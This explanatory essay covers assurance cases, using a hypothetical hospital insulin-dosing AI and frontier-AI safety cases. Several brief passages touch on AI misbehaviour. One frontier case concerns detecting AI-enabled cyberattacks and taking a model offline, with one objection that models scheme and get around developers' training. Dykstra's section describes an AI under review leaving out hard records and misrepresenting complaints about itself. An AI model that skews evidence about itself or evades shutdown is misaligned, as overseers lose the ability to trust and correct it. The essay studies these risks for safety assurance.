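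Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) propose a way to reassess such assumptions in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, presented at the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. Assessors use two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to examine how design features help people anticipate what will happen and stay in control in various scenarios. From this, they identify the claims about human behaviour implicit in the design and record the conditions under which those claims hold. They can repeat the process when they update the safety case, or at other times to look for signs that it needs revision.

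The hospital could apply the idea to a failure of the laboratory's data feed during a night shift. The assessors would ask whether a nurse could tell that the next suggestion will rely on an old reading, and whether the nurse would have time to work out a dose by hand. In March, when each night nurse has eight patients, there might be enough time. If the ward later raises that number to 12, the assessors should ask about time again and repeat the seeded-error test with the heavier workload.

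## Looking for reasons the case might be wrong

The people who build an assurance case usually want the system to go into use. On Ward 6, the supplier wants the sale, and the managers who chose the software want to have chosen well. Someone therefore has to look for reasons the case might be wrong.

### How safety cases have failed

The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The Royal Air Force lost one, XV230, in Afghanistan in 2006. The safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". As Hawkins reports, he concluded in 2009 that preparing the case with proper skill, care and attention would have saved the aircraft, though this is one investigator's judgement after the event.

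Hawkins finds the same three problems with safety cases described in Haddon-Cave's review and in the work of Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of them. The first is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached and to ignore the rest. A safety case encourages this because it starts from the claim that the system is safe. A hospital team might collect ten studies in which similar software did well and never search for one in which it did badly.

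Teams also write the case after they have finished the system, when a bad finding would mean delay and redesign. If the hospital had considered old blood-sugar readings during the design, it might have made the software withhold its suggestion when the readings were out of date. After installation, the hospital is more likely to add a paragraph about the problem to the case than to change the software.

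Finally, a team may write a case only because a rule requires one. One sign of this on Ward 6 would be a manager who approved the case in March and couldn't say in June which patients it covers. Hawkins notes that teams who treat the case as paperwork are also likely to write it late and to look only for evidence that supports it.

### Defeaters against claims, steps and evidence

A defeater is a specific reason why part of a case might be wrong. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) trace the idea to the philosopher John Pollock and classify defeaters by what they challenge.

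| Target | Name | Example on Ward 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | Rebutting defeater | The software displayed a dose above the ceiling during a trial in January |
| A step | Undercutting defeater | The past patients in the review were less ill than the ward's future patients |
| Evidence | Undermining defeater | The specialists saw the model's suggestions before they chose their reference doses |

If the first is true, it refutes the claim that the software never displays such a dose. If either of the others is true, the claim it affects may still be correct, but the hospital has lost its reason for believing it, so the claim's status becomes unresolved.

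Hawkins proposes building the search for defeaters into the writing. The author writes one level of the argument, looks for challenges to every part of it, including its context and assumptions, and deals with them before writing the next level. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and its owner monitors and updates it while the system is in use. Hawkins applies this to the insulin pump:

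| Possible challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as made | Give reasons for trusting the document, such as how the maker produced it |
| Someone may modify the pump and make it unsafe | Rebut the challenge with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Hospital staff may use the pump in unplanned ways | Provide evidence from operation that staff follow the user's guide |
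| The hazard log may be incomplete | Justify how the team compiled it, and monitor for new hazards |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which the log omits | Add the hazard to the log, then deal with it |

Hawkins also separates the argument about risk from the reasons for trusting that argument, such as staff competence. When authors mix the two, readers struggle to find out how the pump prevents harm.

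This approach addresses all three problems in principle, but a worked example can't show that it reduces bias in practice. The approach also relies on authors to criticize their own work. Ready-made questions can help them. For example, the philosopher Douglas Walton lists six questions for arguments that rely on an expert's opinion, including how credible the expert is as a source.

Eliminative argumentation goes further by using the negation step for the main argument. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby illustrate it in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (2024) by trying to rule out every fault in the bulb, switch and wiring of a newly installed light. Engineers have reported success with the method on real systems, including the one that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

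The method addresses only the doubts on the list. Someone could still object that a bulb that works today may burn out next week. Showing that the bulb is a long-lasting LED answers this objection for the bulb, but not for the switch or the wiring. The case's author then has to decide whether "the light is OK" includes the near future. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* warns that eliminative argumentation does not guarantee that engineers will find every relevant defeater.

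### One doubt from start to finish

Suppose a nurse on Ward 6's safety committee thinks the specialists' result, no dangerous dose in 2,000 suggestions, is too good to be true. Under the rules that Bloomfield and colleagues propose, someone can attach even this vague doubt to the specialists' report, and the claims that depend on the report are then unresolved until somebody investigates.

The committee asks how the review worked and states its doubt as a defeater: the specialists saw each suggestion before choosing their own dose. The concern is credible because experiments have found that physicians defer more to AI advice when they see it before making their own judgement. A specialist swayed by a dangerous suggestion would have recorded it as safe.

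The hospital first tries to refute the defeater. The review procedure required the screen to hide the suggestion, but the logs show it was visible in 400 cases. The defeater is therefore true for those cases. This doesn't mean any of the 400 suggestions was dangerous, so the accuracy claim stays unresolved.

The easiest repair would be to drop the 400 cases. The remaining 1,600 would still exceed the 1,497 clean cases needed for a limit of one in 500. But this raises a second defeater, because the 400 patients may differ from the rest. According to the logs, the fault affected one computer, which the specialists had used for most of the patients with kidney disease, so dropping those cases would remove many of the patients most at risk.

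The hospital instead asks two other specialists to choose doses for the 400 patients without seeing the suggestions. They find no dangerous suggestion, so the hospital can again count 2,000 clean cases.

A smaller remaining concern is that the new specialists work at the hospital and may remember how they treated some of these patients. The committee decides that this would affect few cases, and that a remembered dose would be a doctor's choice, not the model's. It accepts the concern as a residual doubt and records its reasons.

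Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping resolved defeaters with the case so that later reviewers can see how they were answered. They quote a colleague who thinks that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Software that can hide resolved defeaters, as theirs can, is a sensible compromise.

Records of defeaters are often poor. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. These include who raised it and their expertise, which version of the system it concerns, why someone accepted or dismissed it, and what should reopen it. Without such details, a team could raise dozens of trivial defeaters, dismiss them all and appear thorough. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two systems but left user studies to future work.

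### When to stop looking, and which doubts may remain

Bloomfield and Rushby test a finished case for indefeasibility. A case passes if its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and are confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

The hospital can apply the test by asking what new information would change its decision. The decision would probably stand if one specialist turned out to have mistyped a patient's age. But if the supplier had trained the model on the same 2,000 patients, the review would be almost worthless as evidence about future patients. The case is not indefeasible until the hospital has ruled that out.

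A team that has barely looked for doubts can also pass this test, because it will know of no serious ones. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want assessors to finish with a "sentencing statement", which covers the doubts they explored and the evidence that could have disproved the case. Another reviewer can then judge how hard the assessors looked.

No team can remove every doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the remaining ones by risk, meaning the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity:

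- A significant doubt is above the threshold for concern by itself. The team must remove it or reduce its risk.
- A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many like it could together exceed the threshold. The team may accept minor doubts only while their combined risk stays below it.
- A negligible doubt would stay below the threshold even with many others like it. The team may accept it.

Their example of a minor doubt comes from software that checks programs for errors. When the software cannot settle a question, human reviewers have to, and they can make mistakes. Ten such questions might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

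The same arithmetic applies on Ward 6. The hospital calculated a rate of 0.75 dangerous doses per 1,000 entries, against a limit of one. Suppose each minor doubt, if true, would add at most 0.02. Ten doubts could raise the rate to 0.95, which is within the limit, but a hundred could raise it to 2.75, even though each would have looked harmless to the person who accepted it. Adding up the worst cases is cautious, but it remains valid even if the doubts share a cause and all turn out to be true.

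Someone has to keep a running total of the doubts accepted across the whole case. Otherwise, if the software team, the pharmacy and the ward each accept 30 minor doubts, nobody may notice that there are 90.

Bloomfield and Rushby never tolerate one kind of doubt, which is that the sub-claims may not establish the claim above them. If they don't establish it, good evidence for them doesn't help.

### Whether assurance cases improve decisions

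Very little measured evidence shows that any of this work improves decisions or prevents accidents. The main study Habli and colleagues found was by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill in 2017. It identified seven claimed benefits, such as more complete coverage than conventional methods alone, but relied entirely on earlier publications and interviews.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) is also a study of practitioners' views. Such studies can show whether engineers find assurance cases useful, but not how many accidents the cases prevent. The survey of offshore companies has the same limitation.

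Habli and colleagues outline a better study, which would compare a structured safety case for aircraft software with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that an aviation software standard requires. Researchers would measure how well engineers understand the software's contribution to hazards and then count software-related safety events over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for conventional wheel brakes but reduces safety events for an aircraft that taxis autonomously. If this is right, assurance cases should help most with unfamiliar systems, including many that use AI.

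Such a study would be expensive. A hospital could run a much smaller one by planting the same errors in a structured case and an ordinary report, giving each document to a different group of reviewers, and counting the errors each group finds. This would test whether the structure improves judgement, but not whether it makes patients safer.

### Safety cases for the most capable AI models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their policies for their most capable models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that work on these safety cases has drifted far from established safety practice. Its founding papers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues say this justification fails unless AI developers also adopt those industries' methods.

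Their main complaint is that many AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a model, and argue that it is safe because tests found no dangerous abilities. In established practice, work on the case starts when the system's development does and continues until the owner retires the system. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument. For an AI model, the earlier decisions might include removing information about weapons from the training data.

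Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. One influential framework covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a known fault, such as a wrongly specified goal, becomes a hazard only when it could cause that much harm, and who decides. They want developers to identify the hazards first, reduce the risk from each, and name someone to accept the remaining risk. Their sample argument covers deceptive models and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and uses evidence from before, during and after deployment.

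Some of their criticisms are less important. They object that a case about cyberattacks connects a claim to evidence without an argument between them. An explanation there would help, but GSN, the notation they use, also connects claims directly to evidence.

Feakins and colleagues also respond to two critics from within AI research. Bowen and colleagues wrote that, under British military standards, developers need only one compelling safety case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues convincingly answer that evaluation of military systems continues until they leave service. Greenblatt argued that safety cases have bad effects on people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that developers making a proper safety case collect evidence about risk throughout development. This is less convincing, because the Nimrod case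 came from an established safety industry and still became a paperwork exercise.

A defender of the newer AI cases could reply that nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from how its developers trained it, so tests of the finished model may be the best evidence available. Feakins and colleagues also expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly on such models. The record of traditional safety cases is weak support for either side, since Habli, one of the three authors, had earlier found the evidence for their value to be poor. But neither reply answers the complaint about timing, because a test measures a model's abilities on one date and developers keep adding new abilities.

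### AI tools that write and criticize cases

An assurance case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023, *Trusta*), so the demand for AI help is obvious. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) quote a prediction that AI could generate certification documents and ask whether any science supports such uses.

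We can learn little about safety from the early measurements. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and PaLM 2 write assurance cases, which were 50% to 80% similar to cases written by people. Those models are now far out of date, and similarity is the wrong measure because a draft could match most of a human-written case and still leave out the most important hazard.

AI may be more useful for finding defeaters. In tests on two systems, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) found that language models could identify both known defeaters and plausible ones that nobody had foreseen. The quality of such defeaters is harder to judge. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes an earlier study by Viger and colleagues in which two safety experts reviewed AI-written defeaters and agreed little about their quality. The paper proposes an automatic rating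 method to reduce this subjectivity. However, if experts can't agree on what makes a defeater good, a consistent rating may still be wrong.

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested four language models as reviewers of complete cases. It assessed how coherent, useful and informative their reviews were, and concluded that a person must stay involved.

Even a perfect AI draft might have a drawback. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from people who do so despite struggling. For the first group, an AI draft would remove the work that makes the case good. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work by making engineers understand their system better, which automation could prevent. This idea needs testing, but it is a good reason to be cautious.

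For now, using AI to suggest defeaters seems safer than using it to write the case. A poor defeater wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a plausible but false claim may end up in the case. The hospital should still limit the number of AI-written defeaters, because reviewers given 500 may start dismissing them unread. It also shouldn't count an AI's failure to find defeaters as evidence of safety unless it has checked how many planted flaws the AI finds.

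### Evidence from the system under review

Security analysts have usually assumed that the software they examine takes no part in the examination. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that AI agents break this assumption because they can write code, test it, summarize the evidence and explain the result to a reviewer. One of Dykstra's examples is an AI-mediated update to an automated insulin delivery system.

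Suppose Ward 6 uses the insulin model to choose 2,000 typical records for the specialists and to summarize the nurses' complaints. The model may leave out records it can't interpret, which are probably the ones where it suggests bad doses. Its summary may then misrepresent the complaints about those doses. The specialists could therefore find nothing wrong even if they made no mistakes.

Hospitals also rely on staff for evidence about the staff's own work, but Dykstra sees several differences between staff and AI systems. A manager can question a colleague and hold that person responsible. People often admit when they are unsure, whereas an AI system's writing sounds much the same whether or not its claims are well founded. Anyone who can change the documents an AI system reads may also be able to influence its conclusions, and its explanation may not describe how it reached them.

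One of Dykstra's design principles is "decoupled evidence". On Ward 6, this would mean hospital staff draw the sample at random from the patient records and a separate system logs each suggestion. An AI system could still summarize the complaints if every statement in the summary links to the original and someone checks a random selection. Using another supplier's model would help only partly, because the two models may make the same mistakes. If the model's own summary is the only record of what it suggested, any claim that depends on that summary should stay unresolved.

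## Judging how much confidence the whole case earns

Suppose Ward 6 has dealt with every serious doubt it found, and all its sub-claims count as supported, though none is certain. An assessor might be 90% confident in one and 80% confident in another, and the safety committee will want to know how confident it should be in the whole claim.

Confidence here is the assessor's probability that a claim is true, which is separate from any rate stated in the claim. For example, an assessor can be 90% confident that nurses will enter a dangerous dose at most once in 1,000 entries.

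Confidence in the whole case depends on how the sub-claims relate to each other, as well as on the confidence in each one. Bloomfield and Rushby take three sub-claims with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and show that confidence in the claim above them could be as low as 0.55 or as high as 0.997, depending on that relationship.

### Rules for combining confidence

| How the sub-claims relate | Calculation | Result |
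|---|---|---|
| All must be true; dependence unknown (sum of doubts) | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 |
| All must be true; independent (product) | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
| All must be true; each builds on the one before (conditional chain) | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate situation, with equal weight (average) | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 |
| All support the same claim; full overlap | The highest of the three | 0.90 |
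| All support the same claim; independent (product of doubts) | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 0.997 |

The Ward 6 calculation depends on three sub-claims being true. Suppose the assessor has 0.90 confidence in the limit on dangerous suggestions, 0.85 in the limit on how often nurses enter a dangerous dose after one, and 0.80 in the limit on how often they do so after a safe suggestion. If no two of the sub-claims could be false together, the chance that at least one is false would be the sum of the doubts, 10% + 15% + 20% = 45%, which leaves 0.55 confidence that all three are true. If the sub-claims are independent, the doubts partly overlap and that confidence is 0.612. The most it can be is 0.80, the lowest of the three figures, which it reaches if the doubts overlap as much as possible. The top claim may deserve a little more confidence than the three sub-claims together, because it can be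 true even when one of them is false.

The conditional chain suits a sequence of events. To correct a dangerous dose, a nurse must notice it and reach a doctor, who must start treatment in time. The assessor estimates how likely the nurse is to reach a doctor after noticing the error, and how likely the doctor is then to start treatment in time. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, assuming the earlier steps succeeded raises the estimate for the second step from 0.85 to 0.89 and for the third from 0.80 to 0.95.

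Sub-claims can also give separate reasons to believe the same thing. The hospital might support the claim that the software never displays a dose above the ceiling with an analysis of the code, an attempt by testers to make the software exceed the ceiling, and a search of the logs from simulated shifts. If these are independent, the remaining doubt is the chance that all three are wrong at once, so confidence is 0.997. If all three rely on the same faulty copy of the software, the weaker two add nothing to the strongest, and confidence stays at 0.90.

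Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average when each sub-claim covers different situations and together they cover all the possible ones. They weight each sub-claim by its share of the risk. In their example, one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, another alone for 30%, and everything else, including both hazards together, for 10%. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the respective sub-claims, the weighted average is 90.5%. This is a reasonable measure of confidence that the system will cope with whichever situation arises, but the wrong one for a claim that it copes with all of them. For the three sub-claims in the table, the average is 0.85, but confidence that all three are true cannot exceed 0.80.

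Choosing the wrong rule can seriously overstate confidence. If the hospital treated the three sub-claims in its calculation as independent reasons for the same conclusion, it would report 99.7% confidence instead of the 61% given by the product rule. The committee would then underestimate the doubt by a factor of about 130.

The opposite mistake is to apply the product rule to independent reasons, which penalizes thorough work. Two independent reasons at 0.90 and 0.85 give a combined confidence of 0.985, and a third at 0.80 raises it to 0.997. Under the product rule, the third reason would lower confidence from 0.765 to 0.612, so the hospital would get a higher figure by leaving it out. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for every step, but now reserve them for special cases, partly because both rules gave very low confidence in the top claim of almost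 any large case.

### How a doubtful sideclaim changes the result

Each step may also have a sideclaim, and Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined figure by the confidence in that sideclaim. In their example, testing makes engineers 95% confident that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis makes them 90% confident. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. But if the engineers are only 90% confident in the sideclaim that the methods are different and independent enough, the result falls to 0.995 × 0.90, or about 89.5%.

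That is less than the 95% they had from testing alone, because the multiplication counts confidence as zero if the sideclaim is false. This is right when everything depends on the sideclaim, such as a sideclaim that the engineers tested the correct program. The result seems too low when the only worry is independence, because the tests would still justify 95% by themselves. Confidence should then be at least 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 99%. Before multiplying, an assessor should ask what evidence would be left if the sideclaim were false.

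Independence matters most when confidence is low. Two sources at 49% confidence each give a combined 74% if they are independent, but without that assumption the combined figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

### A case about AI-enabled cyberattacks

Steve Barrett and colleagues tried the older rules on part of a safety case in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The claim was that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. It had three sub-claims:

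- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day (48%).
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection (81%).
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false (56%).

The product is about 22%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined the example with their new method and concluded that the product is the right rule here, because the sub-claims form a chain and each later figure already assumes that the earlier steps worked.

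Barrett and colleagues made up the inputs behind the 22% to illustrate the method, so it does not estimate how well any real developer would respond. For the shutdown, they assumed 80% confidence from tests of the emergency procedure and 70% confidence in the sideclaim that those tests resembled real conditions, which gives 56%. They derived the other two figures in the same way. They also assumed 80% confidence in a sideclaim that the three activities would follow one another without delay, which lowers the result from 22% to 17%.

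The exercise did show how quickly doubt accumulates. To reach 95% for this small part of the case, each of the seven inputs (three judgements of evidence and four sideclaims) would have to be about 99.3%. A complete case has many more inputs, and several depend on predictions, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to make such predictions. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel had up to five rounds to agree. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, its probabilities were better calibrated (closer to how often the events happened) than those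 of forecasters on the website Metaculus.

The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack case was true. It gave 71% to the objection that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, 67% to the objection that developers have reasons to avoid a shutdown, and 19% to the objection that models scheme and get around the developers' training. Over ten runs, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. But the panel consists of 50 copies of one model, which share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Success on public forecasting questions also doesn't show that the panel can judge objections to a safety case.

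### Graydon and Holloway's critique

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a review for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods. Most of the inventors had supported their method with one example that gave a plausible answer. Only two methods had any empirical support, which came from an experiment with 31 Master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway therefore made small changes to the inventors' examples and checked whether the answers were still plausible. Nine of the 12 methods gave an implausible answer in at least one case.

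One method used Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted instead of dividing it all between "true" and "false". Graydon and Holloway tested it on an argument that a system was safe from 21 hazards, with fairly good evidence for each. Confidence in safety was 0.801. When they replaced the evidence for one hazard with a result that pointed strongly to danger, confidence fell only to 0.765, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked the bad result.

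Next, they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence about it were unchanged, but confidence in safety fell to 0.079. An engineer could therefore make the same system look acceptable or unacceptable by choosing how finely to divide the hazards.

Another method used a standard Bayesian network to judge whether a system was safe once engineers had eliminated the hazards on a list. Confidence in safety was 89.5% when confidence that the list was complete was 85%, and fell only to 86.4% when confidence in the list was 0.1%. The second result is implausibly high, because 0.1% confidence means believing that the list is almost certainly incomplete.

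Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method separates two questions that these methods combine. Reviewers first decide whether the argument is sound and deal with its defeaters, and they calculate confidence only after that. The strongly negative result about one hazard would stop the assessment before the calculation, as would a hazard list that almost nobody believed. Even if someone did the calculation, multiplying by the 0.1% confidence in the list would leave less than 0.1% confidence in safety.

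This answers the extreme examples, but moderate ones are harder to answer. Graydon and Holloway's objection about dividing the list also applies to a simple average. If one sub-claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the average is 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten parts with 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a split contrived, because a good argument divides naturally and confidence in each smaller part would be different. A better defence is to weight the parts by risk. If the ten parts share the original sub-claim's weight, the average stays at 72.5%.

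The reply also does not answer Graydon and Holloway's main complaint, because it includes no experiment showing that the new method is accurate. They suggest three tests: whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments about the same system get similar figures, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. Agreement between assessors would not be enough, since a method that always reported "medium confidence" would pass that test. Until someone runs such tests, the hospital should not base approval on whether a system's calculated confidence exceeds a threshold.

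Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

### What a single number leaves out

A probability also does not show how much somebody knew when they chose it. To address this, *subjective logic*, a form of probabilistic reasoning, records belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. In the version used in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give an expected probability of 90%, with an uncertainty of 0.20. Eighty-nine favourable observations and nine unfavourable ones also give 90%, but with an uncertainty of only 0.02, a difference that a committee shown only the probabilities would not see.

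In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) rate each claim as true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. They call a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and uncertain otherwise. Strong knowledge requires consistent evidence that has an uncontroversial interpretation and was obtained from a trusted source by a recognized method. If the sideclaim of a step is false or uncertain, the claim above is uncertain, however good the sub-claims are.

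Hafver and colleagues use the example of a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. They suppose there is strong evidence that the tool finds cracks in test images as well as experts do. But experts may find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person, so the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection remains uncertain. An average could have hidden this gap. They have not yet tested their method on real cases.

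These labels are safer than a percentage for deciding whether Ward 6 may use its system, and they closely match the claim statuses the hospital already records. But they don't distinguish one uncertainty from another, so if six sub-claims are uncertain, the hospital can't tell from the labels which one to work on first.

### When a Bayesian network is needed

The simple rules can mislead when one fault would affect several sub-claims in different ways. A Bayesian network handles this with a table of probabilities for each fact and arrows showing which facts influence which others.

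In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a program has passed its tests, but the programmers and testers worked from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, the program and the testers' expected answers are probably wrong too, so the program may pass anyway. With the example's probabilities, a correct program passes 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time. If the engineers first make sure the specification is easy to test, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby admit they plucked these probabilities "from the air", but the example is useful because it shows that checking the specification makes the tests much better at catching a bad program.

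Ward 6 would have the same problem if the model and the specialists' reference doses both relied on an outdated treatment guideline.

An ordinary argument diagram doesn't record such connections, so software can't create the network from it. Someone who understands the system has to draw the network. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend the simple rules by default, and a network only for steps with complicated dependencies.

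The effort is hard to predict. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that assessing a case with about 350 parts would take 14 hours with one Bayesian method and 26 hours with one based on Dempster–Shafer theory. They used intuition to set the underlying timings of 30 seconds for each decision about a reasoning step and five minutes to judge each piece of evidence. Five minutes is very little time to judge a report like the specialists' review of 2,000 suggestions. The Bayesian method they modelled follows the argument's structure and mostly uses default settings, so a network drawn by hand to show shared causes would probably take longer.

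### What the numbers are good for

Numbers can help the committee think about how much confidence it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that includes the risk if the argument is wrong:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if it is wrong

The hospital calculated 0.75 dangerous doses per 1,000 entries, against a limit of one. Suppose the clinicians guess that the rate would be five per 1,000 if the argument were wrong. With 61% confidence in the argument, the expected rate is 0.61 × 0.75 + 0.39 × 5, or about 2.4 per 1,000. The committee would need about 94% confidence to bring it down to one. If the clinicians' guess were two per 1,000, 80% would be enough. The hospital could therefore make the system acceptable by collecting more evidence or by limiting the harm if the argument is wrong, for example with a lower dose ceiling.

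Developers can also use the numbers to find the weakest branch. In the cyberattack example, Barrett and colleagues assume that refuting the objection to the monitoring evidence would raise confidence in that evidence from 60% to 85%. Confidence in the seven-day claim would then rise from 17% to 25%. Refuting the objection that staff won't follow the shutdown procedure would raise confidence in the claim only to 20%. None of these figures is reliable by itself, but the comparison suggests working on detection first. The developer can check this by changing the inputs and seeing whether the order stays the same.

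Repairing a stronger branch can be better than repairing the weakest one if it takes less effort. Barrett and colleagues propose a priority score for each doubt. They add the probability that the doubt is justified to the gain in confidence from refuting it, then divide the total by the effort required. In their example, the probabilities are about ten times larger than the gains, so the gain hardly affects the score. Comparing the gain with the effort is simpler.

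On Ward 6, suppose a larger accuracy review would cost £20,000 and, if it went well, raise confidence in the accuracy sub-claim from 0.90 to 0.95. A second seeded-error test would cost £10,000 and could raise confidence in the sub-claim about nurses from 0.85 to 0.95. Under the product rule, the review would raise overall confidence from 61% to 65% and the test would raise it to 68%, roughly twice the gain for half the price. Under the sum of doubts, the gains would be five and ten percentage points. Both methods favour the test, so the hospital can choose it without first settling how the sub-claims depend on each other.

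## Setting expiry dates and granting time-limited permission

The two specialists finished reviewing the insulin model's suggestions in February. In August their report will still describe February accurately, but the hospital will be using it to justify decisions about different patients. The hospital has to decide how long it may rely on the report and who may permit nurses to use the system in the meantime.

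### Why evidence ages when nobody changes the system

A change in the mix of patients can push a ward over its overall limit even if the system is no less accurate for anyone. In the earlier example, patients with kidney disease face ten times the risk of other patients, but the ward meets the limit because they account for only one entry in ten. If their share rises above one in nine, perhaps because a nearby clinic has closed, the ward exceeds the limit.

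Staff behaviour also changes. For example, nurses who checked every suggestion in March might accept them by reflex in June. People who want to misuse a system change their behaviour too. Srivastava notes that the likelihood of an attack depends on the system and its safeguards, so the results of an attack test apply only to the version tested and the level of effort the testers put in.

AI developers have a broader version of this problem, because users find better prompts and tools for a model that hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) therefore treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do.

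The standard for a right answer can also change. If a new guideline recommends less insulin for older patients, some suggestions that the specialists called safe in February may be dangerous by the new standard.

In all these examples the original result is still true, but a sideclaim has failed because the patients, nurses, attackers or reference doses no longer resemble those in the test. Evidence that depends on fewer such sideclaims stays valid longer. For instance, an analysis of the code that enforces the dose ceiling should stay valid as long as that code and the software around it do not change.

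### A date to check and a date to stop

In R-BED, each piece of evidence has a review-by date and may also have a hard expiry. By the review-by date, someone has to check whether the evidence still holds. After the hard expiry nobody may use it, even if it is probably still good. The Ward 6 register might contain these entries:

| Evidence | Gathered | Review by | Hard expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded-error test of nurses | 20 February | 15 April | 20 May |
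| Specialists' review of 2,000 suggestions | 15 February | 1 June | 15 July |
| Analysis of the dose-ceiling code | 10 January | 10 July | None |

The gap between the two dates leaves time to replace the evidence. If a new seeded-error test takes a month to arrange, a review on 15 April is just early enough to finish one by 20 May.

Some changes need checking before the next scheduled review, so Srivastava separates calendar review from reassessment after an event, such as a new model version, a near miss, a breached threshold or a plan to give the system more authority. A calendar review checks whether the evidence and the permission are still current. After an event, the owner checks only the parts of the case it may have affected, which requires a record of what each part depends on. The ward needs both kinds of review because a slow change in the mix of patients may go unreported, and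 a faulty update in April can injure people well before a review in June.

### Choosing the period

The simplest way to set an expiry date is to use a fixed period, such as the one year for which an MOT certificate is valid. Everyone knows when the next test is due, and no supplier can bargain for a longer period. But a fixed rule gives the same period to a system whose setting barely changes and to one whose users change every week.

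R-BED bases the length of a permission mainly on the possible harm. It sorts the ways a system can cause harm into four tiers, using the severity of the harm, the number of people exposed, the strength of the safeguards, the state of the evidence and the speed of detection. The first rule that fits decides the tier, without weights or scores. Severity means the harm that could happen without safeguards, so adding a safeguard doesn't lower it.

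| Tier | Typical situation | Human review | Retest of safeguards | Longest permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Serious harm, with weak safeguards, stale or unresolved evidence, or detection that may come too late | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| T2 | Serious harm, with verified safeguards, current evidence and fast detection | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| T3 | Moderate harm in most cases | Quarterly | Every six months | 365 days |
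| T4 | Everything else | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

A severe or irreversible harm can never fall below T2. On Ward 6, an insulin overdose can kill. Unless the hospital has shown that staff would discover an overdose before it injured the patient, the system belongs in T1, because Srivastava counts an unknown detection time as too slow. Even in T2, a permission starting on 1 March could not cover the whole 184-day claim.

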